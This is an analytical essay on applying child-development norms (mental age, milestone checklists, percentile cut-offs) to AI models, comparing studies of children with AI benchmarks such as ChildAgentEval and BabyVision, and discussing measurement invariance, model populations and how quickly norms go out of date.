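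Within each task, the correlation between a model's accuracy and how easy children found the items was mostly positive but small. This is weaker evidence against a shared order than it seems, because the correlation can be well below 1 even when the orders agree perfectly. Suppose the items' difficulties for children follow a bell curve, and a model fails only the 5% that children find hardest. The correlation is then only about .47, because the model's results don't distinguish between the items it passes. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every mathematics item in the analysis right, so no correlation could be calculated for them.

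The results by question type are more informative. In mathematics, multiplication and fractions were hard for the children, while counting objects in a picture was hardest for the models. Children normally learn to count objects years before they learn fractions, so a checklist in that order would have these skills the wrong way round for many models. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, and models showed the reverse, but this means little because the models were near chance overall. In sentence understanding, the same types of question were relatively hard for both children and models.

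Tan and colleagues also compared which wrong answers children and models chose. If $d_k$ is the share of children who choose option $k$ and $m_k$ is the share of a model's attempts that end in that option, the distance between the two is

$$D_{KL} = \sum_k d_k \ln\frac{d_k}{m_k}$$

Suppose 60% of children choose the right picture, 30% choose one particular wrong picture, and 5% choose each of the other two. A model with the same percentages has a distance of zero. A model that is also right 60% of the time but spreads its errors evenly has a distance of about 0.15.

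In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models came closest to the children with the lowest ability, who were often younger, and larger models came closest to more able children. This is the study's best evidence for something like a mental age. But the distance formula includes the right answer, so a model that rarely makes mistakes will be close to children who rarely make mistakes, even if it makes different ones. In vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the distance depended more on the particular model than on the children's ability.

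### One mental age for an uneven set of abilities

A mental age is informative about a child because a child's abilities tend to grow together. If a girl gets the same total as an average eight-year-old, her vocabulary and reasoning are probably both near that level. An evaluator would learn much less from the same total if it came from a model with an adult's vocabulary and a toddler's grasp of shapes.

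*Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the data to test this. Its benchmark, ChildAgentEval, has ten subtests modelled on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, a standard IQ test. An AI agent takes them in a web browser by clicking, typing and selecting answers. Three subtests cover verbal ability, two cover working memory, three cover perceptual reasoning (such as copying a design with blocks) and two cover processing speed.

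The researchers instructed each agent to act as a child of 7, 10, 13 or 16, then scored it against norms for that age. They converted each result $S$, on the usual IQ scale with an average of 100, into

$$z = \frac{S - 100}{15}$$

An average child gets 0, and a score of −2 is below those of about 98% of children the same age.

In the role of a seven-year-old, GPT-5.4 scored +5.33 on verbal ability, +5.33 on working memory, −2.00 on perceptual reasoning and −1.40 on speed, measured in standard deviations from the average for that age. Its overall score of +2.07 put it ahead of about 98% of seven-year-olds, although it was behind about 98% of them in perceptual reasoning. On a bell curve, only about one child in 20 million would reach +5.33, so no realistic sample of children could establish a norm that high.

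Shen and colleagues did not calculate mental ages, but their scores allow a rough estimate. A model's mental age is the age at which its $z$ would be zero. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored +0.27 overall against 13-year-olds and −0.33 against 16-year-olds, which puts it at about 14. The same calculation for each ability gives:

| Model | Overall | Verbal | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
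| GPT-5.4 | over 16 | over 16 | over 16 | under 7 | under 7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 14 | over 16 | over 16 | 8 | under 7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 14 | over 16 | over 16 | under 7 | under 7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 7½ | 11 | over 16 | under 7 | under 7 |

Neither model with an overall age of 14 is near 14 in any of the four abilities. Qwen3.6-Plus has an overall age of seven and a half but a better memory than the average 16-year-old.

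The ages are not reliable. The norms come from established tables, but the web tasks are new, so converting scores to ages assumes that the new tasks are as hard for children as the originals. Some scores also varied widely between ages. On the comprehension subtest, Gemini-3.1-Pro got 12% of the available points as a seven-year-old and 88% as a ten-year-old.

One possible reason is that ChildAgentEval, like the clinical test, ends a subtest after a set number of zeros in a row. This spares a child from questions that are almost certainly too hard. A model that fails a few easy questions might still pass later ones, but the subtest ends before it reaches them. Denver II's credit for untested tasks has the same weakness.

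### Asking a model to act its age

Telling an agent to act younger did not make it perform like a younger child. GPT-5.4 got 53% of the available points in the role of a seven-year-old, 49% at ten, 46% at 13 and 52% at 16.

Shen and colleagues then tried a more elaborate method. They analysed speech and writing by children and adolescents aged 6 to 17, and had another language model turn the results into instructions for each age group. These limited the agent's vocabulary, how much it could remember between pages and how many steps of reasoning it could take. GPT-5.4's total now rose with the target age, from 41% to 42%, 49% and 50%. Four scores would land in ascending order by chance one time in 24, but the other three proprietary models showed a similar pattern.

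The rise mainly shows that the restrictions worked, since the researchers designed them to be tighter for younger ages. The restrictions did not give GPT-5.4 a childlike mix of abilities. In the youngest role, it still scored +3.87 on verbal ability, +5.33 on working memory and −2.13 on perceptual reasoning. Gemini-3.1-Pro came closer, with +1.93, +1.47 and +0.40 on the same measures, though its speed score was −2.73.

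### Two tests without proper child norms

Some studies that compare models with children have little or no data on children. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on ten visual tasks, such as reading a clock, following one line through a tangle and finding a hidden shape. The best model, GPT-5, scored 67.33 out of 100, while children aged six and seven averaged 95.32.

That average comes from three children. Even if all three pass a question, the share of children their age who can pass it could plausibly be as low as 37%, because at that rate three children would all pass about 5% of the time ($0.37^3 \approx 0.05$). KidVis therefore shows that young children can do these tasks, but it can't show how a typical six-year-old performs or provide percentiles.

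GPT-5's scores on the six abilities in the test were uneven, ranging from 48 for visual tracking to 82 for visual memory, while the children's ranged only from 94 to 96. The children's scores would probably have varied more on a harder test.

*BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started from a much better instrument, the NIH Baby Toolbox, a standardised American assessment for children up to 42 months old. The researchers adapted its vision-related measures into ten tasks for models. They replaced most of the cartoons with frames from real video and used multiple-choice answers instead of eye tracking, so the original norms no longer apply. GPT-5 scored 87.6%, compared with an average of 93.0% for adult volunteers. Nobody can yet convert GPT-5's score into an age, and the researchers expect their survey of children to take a couple of years.

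Each Toolbox measure has an intended age range, which still allows a rough check of the order. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on head-camera video from three infants aged about 6 to 32 months, then gave it practice examples for most of the tasks. The model was right 99.7% of the time on one version of a task for children from 25 months, choosing which of two pictures shows more objects. It did little better than guessing at matching a word to one of two pictures, a measure for infants aged 6 to 24 months.

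The model had practised comparing quantities but not the task for younger infants, so the order of its skills partly reflects what the researchers chose to train. But practice wasn't always enough. After 22,400 examples of a four-picture vocabulary task, it was right only 32.4% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Even a model that learned from what babies saw and heard did not acquire these skills in the Toolbox's order.

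### When the same question measures something different

A child and a model can get the same score for different reasons. Psychologists use the term *measurement invariance* for the condition that a test measures the same thing in the same way in two groups. For a single item, it requires that

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{ability}, \text{child}) = P(\text{pass} \mid \text{ability}, \text{model})$$

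so that once ability is known, it makes no difference which group the test-taker belongs to. In a Rasch model, this means that each item has the same difficulty for both groups.

Suppose counting objects in a picture has a difficulty of −1 logit for children and +1 for models, while multiplication has a difficulty of +1 for children and −1 for models. Ignoring guesses, a child with an ability of 0 passes the counting item 73% of the time and the multiplication item 27% of the time. A model with an ability of 0 has the reverse pass rates. Both pass one of the two items on average, so they would get the same mental age despite having opposite strengths.

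Differences of this kind also occur among children, as they did between the Dutch girls and boys on a few skills. Test developers can tolerate or drop a few such items, but the problem is much bigger if they make up a large part of the test.

One task in *KidVis* shows animals with the wrong number of body parts, such as a cat with five legs. A child who counts the legs answers five. Models often answered four, which suggests that they relied on the usual number of legs for a cat instead of counting. Both methods give the right answer for a picture of a normal cat, so an evaluator would credit the model with counting even if it had not counted.

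The memory and speed scores in ChildAgentEval have a similar weakness. A child struggles to repeat a long series of digits because she can hold only a few in mind, but an agent can copy them if they are still in its input. Shen and colleagues put the sequences on separate pages to prevent this, but GPT-5.4 still got every digit-span item right in every role, so the subtest probably wasn't measuring a limit like a child's. The coding subtest counts correct operations within a time limit, so an agent's score may depend partly on how quickly the browser and the model's servers respond.

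The wording of the prompt can also affect a model's score. When Tan and colleagues tried different prompts on a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, its vocabulary score ranged from 48.2% to 84.1%. A mental age based on the lowest score would be much lower than one based on the highest.

To check invariance properly, researchers could estimate each item's difficulty separately in large groups of children and models. If the items are invariant, the two sets of difficulties should differ only by random error and a constant that depends on where each scale puts its zero. The *LEVANTE-bench* results suggest that reasoning tasks would fail this check. Sentence understanding might come closer to passing, so the result could vary by subtest.

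### Finding specific gaps

Children's tests can still be useful without converting a model's score to a mental age. If most six-year-olds can follow a line through a tangle, the task needs no specialist knowledge and the instructions are probably clear. A model that fails it has a gap that an exam in law or chemistry would probably miss. This use of the test is criterion-referenced, so it doesn't require the model to resemble a child in other ways.

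*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used 388 visual questions of 22 types in this way. The best model at the time, Gemini 3 Pro, got 49.7% right, compared with 94.1% for adults. It scored 83.3% on one type of line-following question, but 13.2% on another and 20.5% on counting stacked blocks. A developer can see from these scores which skills to work on, but could not see that from a mental age.

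The study also tested 80 children from one school, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, on a short version with 20 questions. Most models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

Those comparisons went out of date within months. Developers' own model cards, from Kimi in July 2026 and Qwen in August, report these scores on BabyVision:

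| Model | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 88.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 90.5% |

With code, the best model scores within four points of the adults. But code lets a model enlarge part of a picture or compare two shapes pixel by pixel, which the children could not do. The score with code is the relevant one for evaluating what a deployed system can do. The score without code better measures what the model can see unaided, and it more than doubled between the two Qwen models. Some of that gain could come from training on similar puzzles.

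These newer scores can't be converted into ages, because the children took only the short version. They also don't show that models now match people at visual tasks in general, since Claude Fable 5 failed nearly all the puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers*, which people find easy.

The mental-rotation result may not last either, because special-purpose vision networks can already do the task, according to research that Tan and colleagues cite. The most capable models they tested were GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, so an evaluator would have to run the task again before listing mental rotation as a gap in any later model.

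## What could stand in for age and for the population of children

A doctor can look up a child's age without testing the child. Age advances at the same rate for every child, and nobody can choose it. If one 13-month-old walks and another doesn't, the difference lies in the children, because both have had the same time to learn. Several measures could stand in for age in AI models, but each lacks at least one of these properties.

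### Candidates for a clock

The number of training tokens is the closest match to a child's age. It starts at zero, rises throughout pretraining, and comes from the developer's log instead of a test. But the developer chooses the training text, its order, and when to stop. In the experiment by Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, a model first trained on formal logic needed 36 billion fewer tokens of ordinary text to reach the same accuracy as a model that hadn't been. Models made by averaging the weights of several existing models don't have a token count of their own. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists the 143 models of one Qwen family, including some made this way.

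Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, takes the size of the model into account. A common approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model that reads 2 trillion tokens and a 70-billion-parameter model that reads 200 billion both need about $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations. They would be the same age, although one has read ten times as much text. The latent-variable study suggests that they could also reach mathematical and common-sense milestones in opposite orders.

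The number of parameters usually stays fixed during training, so it is more like a body measurement than an age. It is also a poor guide to ability. In September 2026, Epoch AI's index put Falcon-180B at 112 and phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, at 117. The margins of error overlap, but Falcon-180B had no clear advantage despite being 47 times as large.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It tracks learning more closely than a token count does, but it is itself a test result and depends on the text used. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) points out that some companies don't reveal the probabilities their models assign, so outsiders often can't calculate loss. Instruction tuning can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text while it improves at other tasks, in which case its age as measured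 by loss would go down.

A release date is public and requires no test, but the company chooses it, and models released on the same day can differ in capability. On 24 February 2023, Meta released four sizes of LLaMA, whose scores on the index range from 96 to 110. At the recent pace, frontier models take about a year to improve by that much. A release date is also closer to a year of birth than to an age. Unlike a child born in March 2023, the original GPT-4 has not developed since then, and later models do better because they are different models.

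Release date is a better substitute for age when only record-setting models are counted. Epoch AI fitted a line to their scores, and its 90% prediction interval for a new record in June 2026 was eight points wide, or about seven months of progress. But the line includes only models that beat every earlier one, so record scores would rise over time even if all other releases were erratic.

The remaining measure of this kind is the inference budget, the amount of computation a model may use to answer. The evaluator sets it and can lower it again, so if it stood in for age, one model could have several ages on the same day. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked models to name, in one word, an example of a category such as trees. Of 25 models whose reasoning users can switch off, 22 gave more conventional answers with reasoning on. A setting like this is best treated as a condition of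 the test, like the time limit in an exam.

### Using a capability score as age

A general capability score could stand in for age because it already combines many results, but the argument is circular if the score includes the milestones it is supposed to date.

Imagine ten unrelated tasks and a large group of models that pass or fail each one by the toss of a coin. Let a model's "age" be the number of tasks it passes. Among models that pass $s$ tasks, the share who pass any particular task $i$ is

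$$P(\text{pass } i \mid \text{age} = s) = \frac{s}{10}$$

Of the models aged 2, 20% pass the task, compared with 80% of those aged 8. The pass rate on each of the ten tasks would rise smoothly with age, as it does for walking or talking in children, even though the models aren't developing. If the evaluator instead calculates age from only the other nine tasks, the rise disappears and 50% of models pass at every age.

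An evaluator can therefore avoid the worst of the problem by leaving the milestone in question, and any near-duplicates of it, out of the score. The score could then show that a model's coding lags behind its other abilities, but it still could not show that the model as a whole is behind. A two-year-old who can do very little is delayed, whereas a model that can do very little gets a low score and so counts as young.

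A model's score on the scale can also change. GPT-4 from March 2023 scored 126 in Epoch AI's September table, with an interval of 121 to 130, and 122 in a later Globaia chart drawn from Epoch AI's data. The score probably changed because the index estimates all models together, so new results can change the scores of old ones.

### What is in a population of models

WHO's 816 children were separate people, and the researchers had rules for choosing them. An evaluator who wants norms for models usually has to use whichever models are available. Parikh tested 105 models that one online service offered, and calls them an "availability sample".

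Let a model's percentile be the share of the population that it beats. Suppose it beats 12 of 20 models, and someone then adds 30 fine-tuned copies of either a weak model or a strong one:

| Population | Models beaten | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Original 20 | 12 of 20 | 60th |
| With 30 copies of a weaker model | 42 of 50 | 84th |
| With 30 copies of a stronger model | 12 of 50 | 24th |

The model is the same in all three rows. Copies can also reverse the order of milestones. Suppose 12 of the original 20 models pass milestone A and 8 pass milestone B, so A comes first. If 30 copies of one model are added, and all pass B and fail A, the pass rates become 24% for A and 76% for B. A checklist based on the larger population would put B first because one model with an unusual set of skills was copied many times.

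Fine-tuned copies are very common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found sprawling family trees. Two models with the same parent tend to have descriptions and metadata more like each other's than like the parent's.

One remedy is to count each family once. *RamanBench* (2026), which compares methods for identifying substances from scattered light, checked its rankings by keeping only the best model from each family, and the same type of model still came first. For percentiles, though, keeping only the best models would make the population look stronger than it is. Parikh instead drew one model at random from each family, 200 times. In a separate check, he scored each model against a comparison group that excluded its relatives. The ranking hardly changed overall, but GPT-5.6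 Sol, which has 15 relatives in the sample, moved from 25th to 17th place.

Someone first has to know which models belong to the same family, and companies do not always disclose this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two. Models' behaviour can help reveal such links. *LLM DNA* (2025) built a family tree from how models respond, without using their release dates, and the tree generally matched their known history.

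Companies also choose which models the public sees. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite a case in which Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 and released the best. Yang and Chen calculate that, because variants of one model resemble each other, this leaves about as much room for luck as 5 to 19 independent attempts. WHO's analysis included the 22 children who had not met its walking criteria by 24 months. Companies may never release the equivalent models, so norms based on released models will probably be too demanding.

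Restricting the population to open models would instead make the norms easier to meet. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on the index. So a model could rank near the top of one population but be ordinary in the other.

### How much independent evidence the models provide

Asking the same model a question a thousand times gives a better estimate of how that model answers, but it does not add test-takers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns psychologists that treating these answers as if they came from separate participants makes results look more certain than they are. Treating different models as separate participants can cause the same problem to a lesser degree.

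Survey statisticians estimate the loss with an *effective sample size*. If $n$ models fall into groups of $m$, and members of a group have correlation $r$, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, treated nine models from seven families as one group and had them judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their mistakes had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the group equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were equivalent to only about two independent judges on similar tasks.

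This does not mean that only two independent models exist. If models all find the same questions hard, as an ordered checklist predicts, they will make many of the same mistakes. Kohli tried to allow for difficulty, but measured it by how much people disagreed about each question, and models often find different questions hard than people do. People also share mistakes, and Kohli's figures for human annotators are between 4.0 and 5.8.

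For norms, it matters how much more alike related models are than unrelated ones. Yang and Chen found that scores typically had a correlation of 0.71 between sibling models and 0.50 between models from different providers, or 0.60 when those models were equally accurate. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels, found correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between relatives and other pairs among 15 small models making rough numerical estimates. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even across companies and architectures. Family membership therefore seems to matter, but removing relatives may leave a lot of similarity behind.

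Similarity within model families could make a milestone table much less precise. Take 100 models in ten families of ten, and suppose that results on a milestone correlate at 0.5 within each family. The 100 models then give about as much information as 18 independent ones. If half of them pass, the 95% margin of error is about 23 percentage points either way, instead of 10 for 100 independent models. That is enough to distinguish an easy milestone from a hard one, but not to locate a 90th or 99th percentile precisely.

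### What a healthy model could be

For its growth standards, WHO selected 8,440 children in six countries by their health and the conditions in which they grew up, not by how quickly they grew. It argues that a standard of this kind would probably have revealed the obesity epidemic earlier. If a chart is repeatedly updated from a population that is getting heavier, excess weight starts to look normal.

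Norms drawn from models can hide a peculiarity that the models share in the same way. When Parikh asked models to name a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak". In an American study that asked people to list trees, 31% named oak first. A model that always says "oak" would therefore look normal compared with other models, even though most people in the study didn't name oak first.

To copy WHO's approach, an evaluator would need to choose models before seeing their scores, using conditions that are known to be good. The evaluator could require that the training data did not contain the test questions, that no fault interrupted training, and that the tested version works as its developer intended. These rules would be worth having because they would exclude runs like the two Pythia runs that suddenly lost accuracy, much as a growth study excludes children with serious illnesses.

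A percentile table for models can be a reference, but it is hard to see how it could be a standard, because it would not establish how a model *should* develop. Pediatricians agree that a child should learn to walk, but there is no similar agreement that a model should learn chemistry before law, and it may be best if models never acquire some dangerous abilities. People would have to decide separately which abilities they want models to have.

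### How quickly the norms go out of date

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models without built-in reasoning. At that rate, a model's percentile can fall quickly. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, more than any of the 14 other models in the table released between 1 June and 13 August that year. That score would have beaten only five of the 24 models released in the same weeks of 2026, putting GPT-5 at about the 21st percentile.

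The pace may have increased since then. According to Globaia, the best score reached 174 in November 2026. Epoch AI's trend line implies 168 for that month, with a 90% interval of about 164 to 174. One model at the upper edge of the interval is weak evidence of acceleration, but norms based on the September trend would already have been about five months behind.

Intelligence testing has the same problem, but it develops more slowly. Average IQ scores in the United States have risen by about three points a decade, a trend called the *Flynn effect*. A person who takes an old test is compared with an earlier, lower-scoring population, so their score is too high. Publishers usually collect new norms every 10 to 15 years.

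When they do, some people seem to decline. *Longitudinal IQ Trends in Children Diagnosed with Emotional Disturbance* found that children's IQs dropped substantially when schools retested them on a newer version of the test, while children who took the same version again gained slightly. A school that looked only at the scores might have concluded that its support was failing.

The error can even affect whether a person can be executed. In 2002 the US Supreme Court prohibited the execution of people with an intellectual disability, and an IQ of about 70 or below is part of the diagnosis. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) describes the usual correction, which subtracts 0.3 points for every year since the norms were collected. A score of 73 in 2024 on a test normed in 2008 would be corrected to 68.2.

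However, when 186 people took both that test and its 2024 successor, the difference in their scores implied a rise of only 1.2 points a decade. At that rate, the corrected score is 71.1, which is above 70 instead of below it. An evaluator who adjusts old AI norms by assuming a steady rise of 14 points a year risks a similar error, since the rate has already changed once.

Model scores have risen much faster than human IQ scores. The average score of the models released in those weeks rose from 142.6 in 2025 to 154.0 in 2026, an increase of 2.3 times the standard deviation of the 2026 group. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so at three points a decade, the average IQ would take more than a century to rise by 2.3 standard deviations.

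A single correction also can't be right for every milestone in a table. *To g or Not to g?* analysed 1,187 children tested between 1957 and 1999 and found that the gains differed substantially between subtests. If models improve faster at coding than at reading pictures, their coding milestones will go out of date sooner, and milestones that are close together may change order.

New norms are necessary, but they break comparisons with old results. The developer of the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a model 0 if it matches a lower reference model and 1 if it matches an upper one:

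$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{s-f}{h-f}$$

where $s$ is the model's score, $f$ the lower reference and $h$ the upper one. With references of 40 and 80, a score of 70 becomes 0.75. If the developer replaces the upper reference with a model that scores 100, the same result becomes 0.5. The report warns that scores are comparable only when they use the same references.

An evaluator should therefore date every set of norms and keep the old ones. Parikh does this by saving each version of the comparison group. When he retested 41 models after up to three months, their answers had changed no more than chance would explain. Over the same period, his sample grew from 44 models to 105. So the norms will probably change mainly because new models join the population.

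The strongest new models are especially important to include. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), removing strong reference models damaged estimates of other models' abilities much more than removing weak ones did.

### Norms for one recipe

Most of these difficulties shrink if the population consists of repeated training runs of one recipe. All the runs have the same design and learn from the same text, so the number of training steps means the same thing in every run and can serve as age. The researcher can read it from a log. The population is also clearly defined as every run the recipe could produce with a different random start, and each new run is a draw from it.

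Van der Wal and colleagues' Pythia runs come close to this. In the ten smallest, the first stage of training lasted about 5,000 steps, give or take 700. A developer could use these figures the way a pediatrician uses a milestone table. If a new run of the same recipe were still in that stage at 8,000 steps, the developer would have good reason to look for a fault.

Ten runs are enough for a typical age but not for a strict cut-off. For a 95% chance that at least one run is slower than the true 95th percentile age, the number of runs $n$ must satisfy

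$$1 - 0.95^n \ge 0.95$$

which requires 59 runs. The 99th percentile requires 299. This is affordable only for small models.

Fine-tuning takes less compute than pretraining. Yang and Chen fine-tuned 20 versions of each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, varying the data, the length of training and the random seed according to a preset plan. The versions of one model could provide norms for fine-tuning, but not for pretraining, which they all share. The norms also might not apply to other fine-tuning methods, because ten versions trained on preferences between answers stayed much more alike than the others.

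A developer can use narrow norms to check whether a run is going normally, but an outside evaluator can't use them to judge whether another company's model is early or late. They are also hardest to obtain for the models that matter most, because a developer that can afford to train its largest model only once would have to set the norms on smaller ones and assume that they still apply. The Pythia experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since both runs that went wrong were among those for the largest models.

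## Where to set the pass rule and the percentile cut-off

Suppose a parent reads that most babies copy sounds by nine months. To use that milestone, she needs to know the *pass rule*, which is how well and how often a baby must copy sounds, and the *percentile cut-off*, which is whether "most" means 55% of babies or 95%. She also needs a *rule for action* to decide whether to see a doctor if her baby misses this one milestone. Changing any of these can change which children a doctor follows up, or which AI models an evaluator flags.

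### How much depends on the pass rule

*Establishing New Norms for Developmental Milestones* (Sheldrick, Schlichting and colleagues, 2019) analysed 41,465 questionnaires that parents in three American states had filled in. Parents rated each behaviour "not yet", "somewhat" or "very much". The researchers matched 26 of the questions with 31 milestones on the checklists that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published at the time.

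The results depended heavily on how they treated "somewhat". According to Boston University's *Some Child Development Milestones May Be Too Early*, when "somewhat" counted as a pass, generally more than 90% of children had reached a milestone by the CDC's age. When only "very much" counted, fewer than half had reached several of them. These are three examples, the last of them from Williams (2020), in *New data establishes norms for developmental milestones*:

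| Behaviour | Age | "Somewhat" or "very much" | "Very much" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies sounds | 9 months | 93% | 44% |
| Plays games like peek-a-boo | 9 months | about 90% | 49% |
| Responds to own name | 6 months | 97% | 63% |

If a doctor follows up every nine-month-old who doesn't copy sounds, she will see 7% of babies under the lenient rule and 56% under the strict one. The babies and their age are the same in both cases, so the eightfold difference comes from the rule alone.

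"Somewhat" is also ambiguous. It could describe a baby who copies sounds clearly but rarely, or one who copies them often but badly. A model's partial success is ambiguous in the same way, since the model may complete the whole task on some attempts or only part of it on every attempt.

Published checklists seldom settle where to set the pass rule or the percentile cut-off. Boston Children's Hospital's *Developmental milestone checklists don't always agree, finds study* describes a comparison of four well-regarded lists that together contained 728 distinct behaviours. Only 40 appeared on all four, and barely half of those had the same target age on every list. One list had children dressing and undressing themselves at 36 months and another at 60. Many milestones were listed without the percentage of children who reach them by the target age, so a reader can't tell whether a two-year difference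 comes from a stricter definition of dressing or from a higher cut-off.

The same age on two checklists may mean different things. The CDC's current checklist lists putting two words together at 24 months, the age by which the CDC expects at least 75% of children to do it. *Psychometric Assessment of Pilot Language and Communication Items*, by Hutchins, Robinson and colleagues, also places this skill at age two, based on answers from the parents of 14,573 American children. But its cut-off is about 90%, and its "age two" covers the whole year up to the third birthday.

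### The CDC's move from 50% to 75%

The CDC first published its checklists in 2004, adapting them from a parenting book that did not cite sources for its milestones. It later paid the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) to convene eight experts to revise them. The new lists came out in February 2022, and Zubler, Wiggins and colleagues describe the work in *Evidence-Informed Milestones for Developmental Surveillance Tools*.

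The experts' main change was to the cut-off, which they set so that at least 75% of children should be expected to reach each milestone by the listed age. Lists of this kind usually give the average or median age for a skill, and half of all children miss a median milestone. A parent whose child misses one therefore learns very little, and a doctor can reasonably suggest waiting. In CDC focus groups, parents of children with disabilities said this advice had delayed their child's diagnosis. The experts also considered cut-offs of 85% and 90%, but thought these would leave too many at-risk children without extra screening.

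The old checklists also had 77 separate warning signs. The experts dropped these because missing a milestone that most children reach is already a reason to look more closely. About three quarters of the warning signs have a matching milestone on the new lists.

The revision cut the number of milestones from 216 on ten checklists to 159 on twelve, with new lists for 15 and 30 months. Of these, 94 came from the old lists and 65 were new. The experts moved 31 of the 94 to a different age, 21 of them to an older one. Some revisions changed both the pass rule and the age. "Begins to pass things from one hand to another", at six months, became "Moves things from one hand to her other hand", at nine months. A child can meet the "begins to" version long before she meets the new one, so part of the three-month shift comes from the change in wording.

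Normative data, meaning measured pass rates at known ages, supported 127 of the 159 milestones (80%), though 32 of these had only one source. For the other 32 milestones, the experts relied on screening tests, published clinical opinion and their own judgement. The evidence was strongest for movement and weakest for social and emotional skills. "At least 75%" is therefore an expectation that eight experts agreed on, without measured pass rates for a fifth of the milestones.

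The 75% cut-off is also a minimum, because doctors see children at fixed ages and each milestone has to go on the list for one of those visits. Zubler and colleagues give the example of a skill that 50% of children reach at 11 months and 90% at 16, which they would put on the 15-month list. If the ages follow the log-logistic curve that WHO used for walking, 75% of children have this skill at about 13.3 months and about 86% have it by 15 months. A child who misses it at the 15-month visit is therefore in the slowest seventh rather than the slowest quarter.

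#### Crawling

The revision also removed crawling. Disability Scoop's *Changes To CDC's Developmental Milestone Checklists Met With Skepticism* quotes a spokeswoman for the American Physical Therapy Association, which had met with the CDC about it. She said researchers define crawling inconsistently and disagree about when children should crawl.

The problem was therefore mostly with the pass rule. In the WHO study, 90% of the children who crawled on hands and knees did so by 10.5 months. That is about 86% of the whole sample, which included 35 children who never crawled that way, so crawling could have met a 75% cut-off at the 12-month visit if everyone had used WHO's definition. But if a list has only the word "crawls", parents must decide whether shuffling on the bottom or dragging the belly along the floor counts. The new lists include other signs that a child can get around, such as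 walking along furniture by 12 months.

#### The speech therapists' objection

The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), which represents speech therapists, feared that the new ages would delay help. Disability Scoop gives the example of a child who hasn't started to talk, which was a cause for concern at 12 months under the old list and is now one at 15 months. In its *Frequently Asked Questions CDC and AAP Developmental Milestones*, ASHA accepts that the aim was to find more children earlier. But its members already saw children later than they should, and worried that moving any skill to an older age would "entrench" the habit of waiting.

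Paul Lipkin, a pediatrician who worked on the revision, replied that it should lead to more referrals, because the 50% cut-off had encouraged families and doctors to wait. In a response that ASHA published, the CDC added that the lists are not screening tests or standards and should not affect which children qualify for services.

Lipkin and ASHA could both be right. Suppose that, of 100 families with a late-talking child, 30 would seek help after a miss on the old list at 12 months, and those 30 plus 50 others would seek help after a miss on the new list at 15 months. The revision would then bring in 50 more families, which was Lipkin's concern, but make the other 30 wait three months longer, which was ASHA's. Nobody knew the real numbers, and Zubler and colleagues acknowledge that no one had tested whether their checklists, or any others, lead to appropriate screening.

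ASHA published its own milestones in November 2023. It also gives the ages by which at least 75% of children have each skill, so the two organisations now use the same cut-off, though they might disagree about the age for a particular word or sound.

### How many misses should lead to action

Two of the revision's authors, Zubler and Whitaker (2022), in *CDC's Revised Developmental Milestone Checklists*, write that doctors should consider further screening for a child who misses any milestone. That sounds like a small group of children, but the new lists have about 13 milestones each. If exactly 75% of children pass each one, and passing one has no bearing on passing another, the share who pass all 13 is

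$$0.75^{13} \approx 0.024$$

or 2.4%. The other 97.6% would miss at least one. With 90% passing each item, 25% of children would pass them all, and with 95% it would be 51%.

Real children's results are correlated across items, which raises these figures. Suppose 60% of children pass each item 95% of the time and the other 40% do so 45% of the time. The average pass rate is still 75%, but about 31% of children pass all 13 items. If the same children passed every item, that share would be 75%. Many CDC milestones also have pass rates well above the minimum. Even so, a rule that flags a child for a single miss will flag far more than a quarter of children unless nearly the same children pass every item.

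Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens next. Let $p$ be the chance that a flagged child really has a delay, $M$ the cost of missing a delay and $F$ the cost of a false alarm. Acting is worthwhile when $pM > (1-p)F$, which means when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

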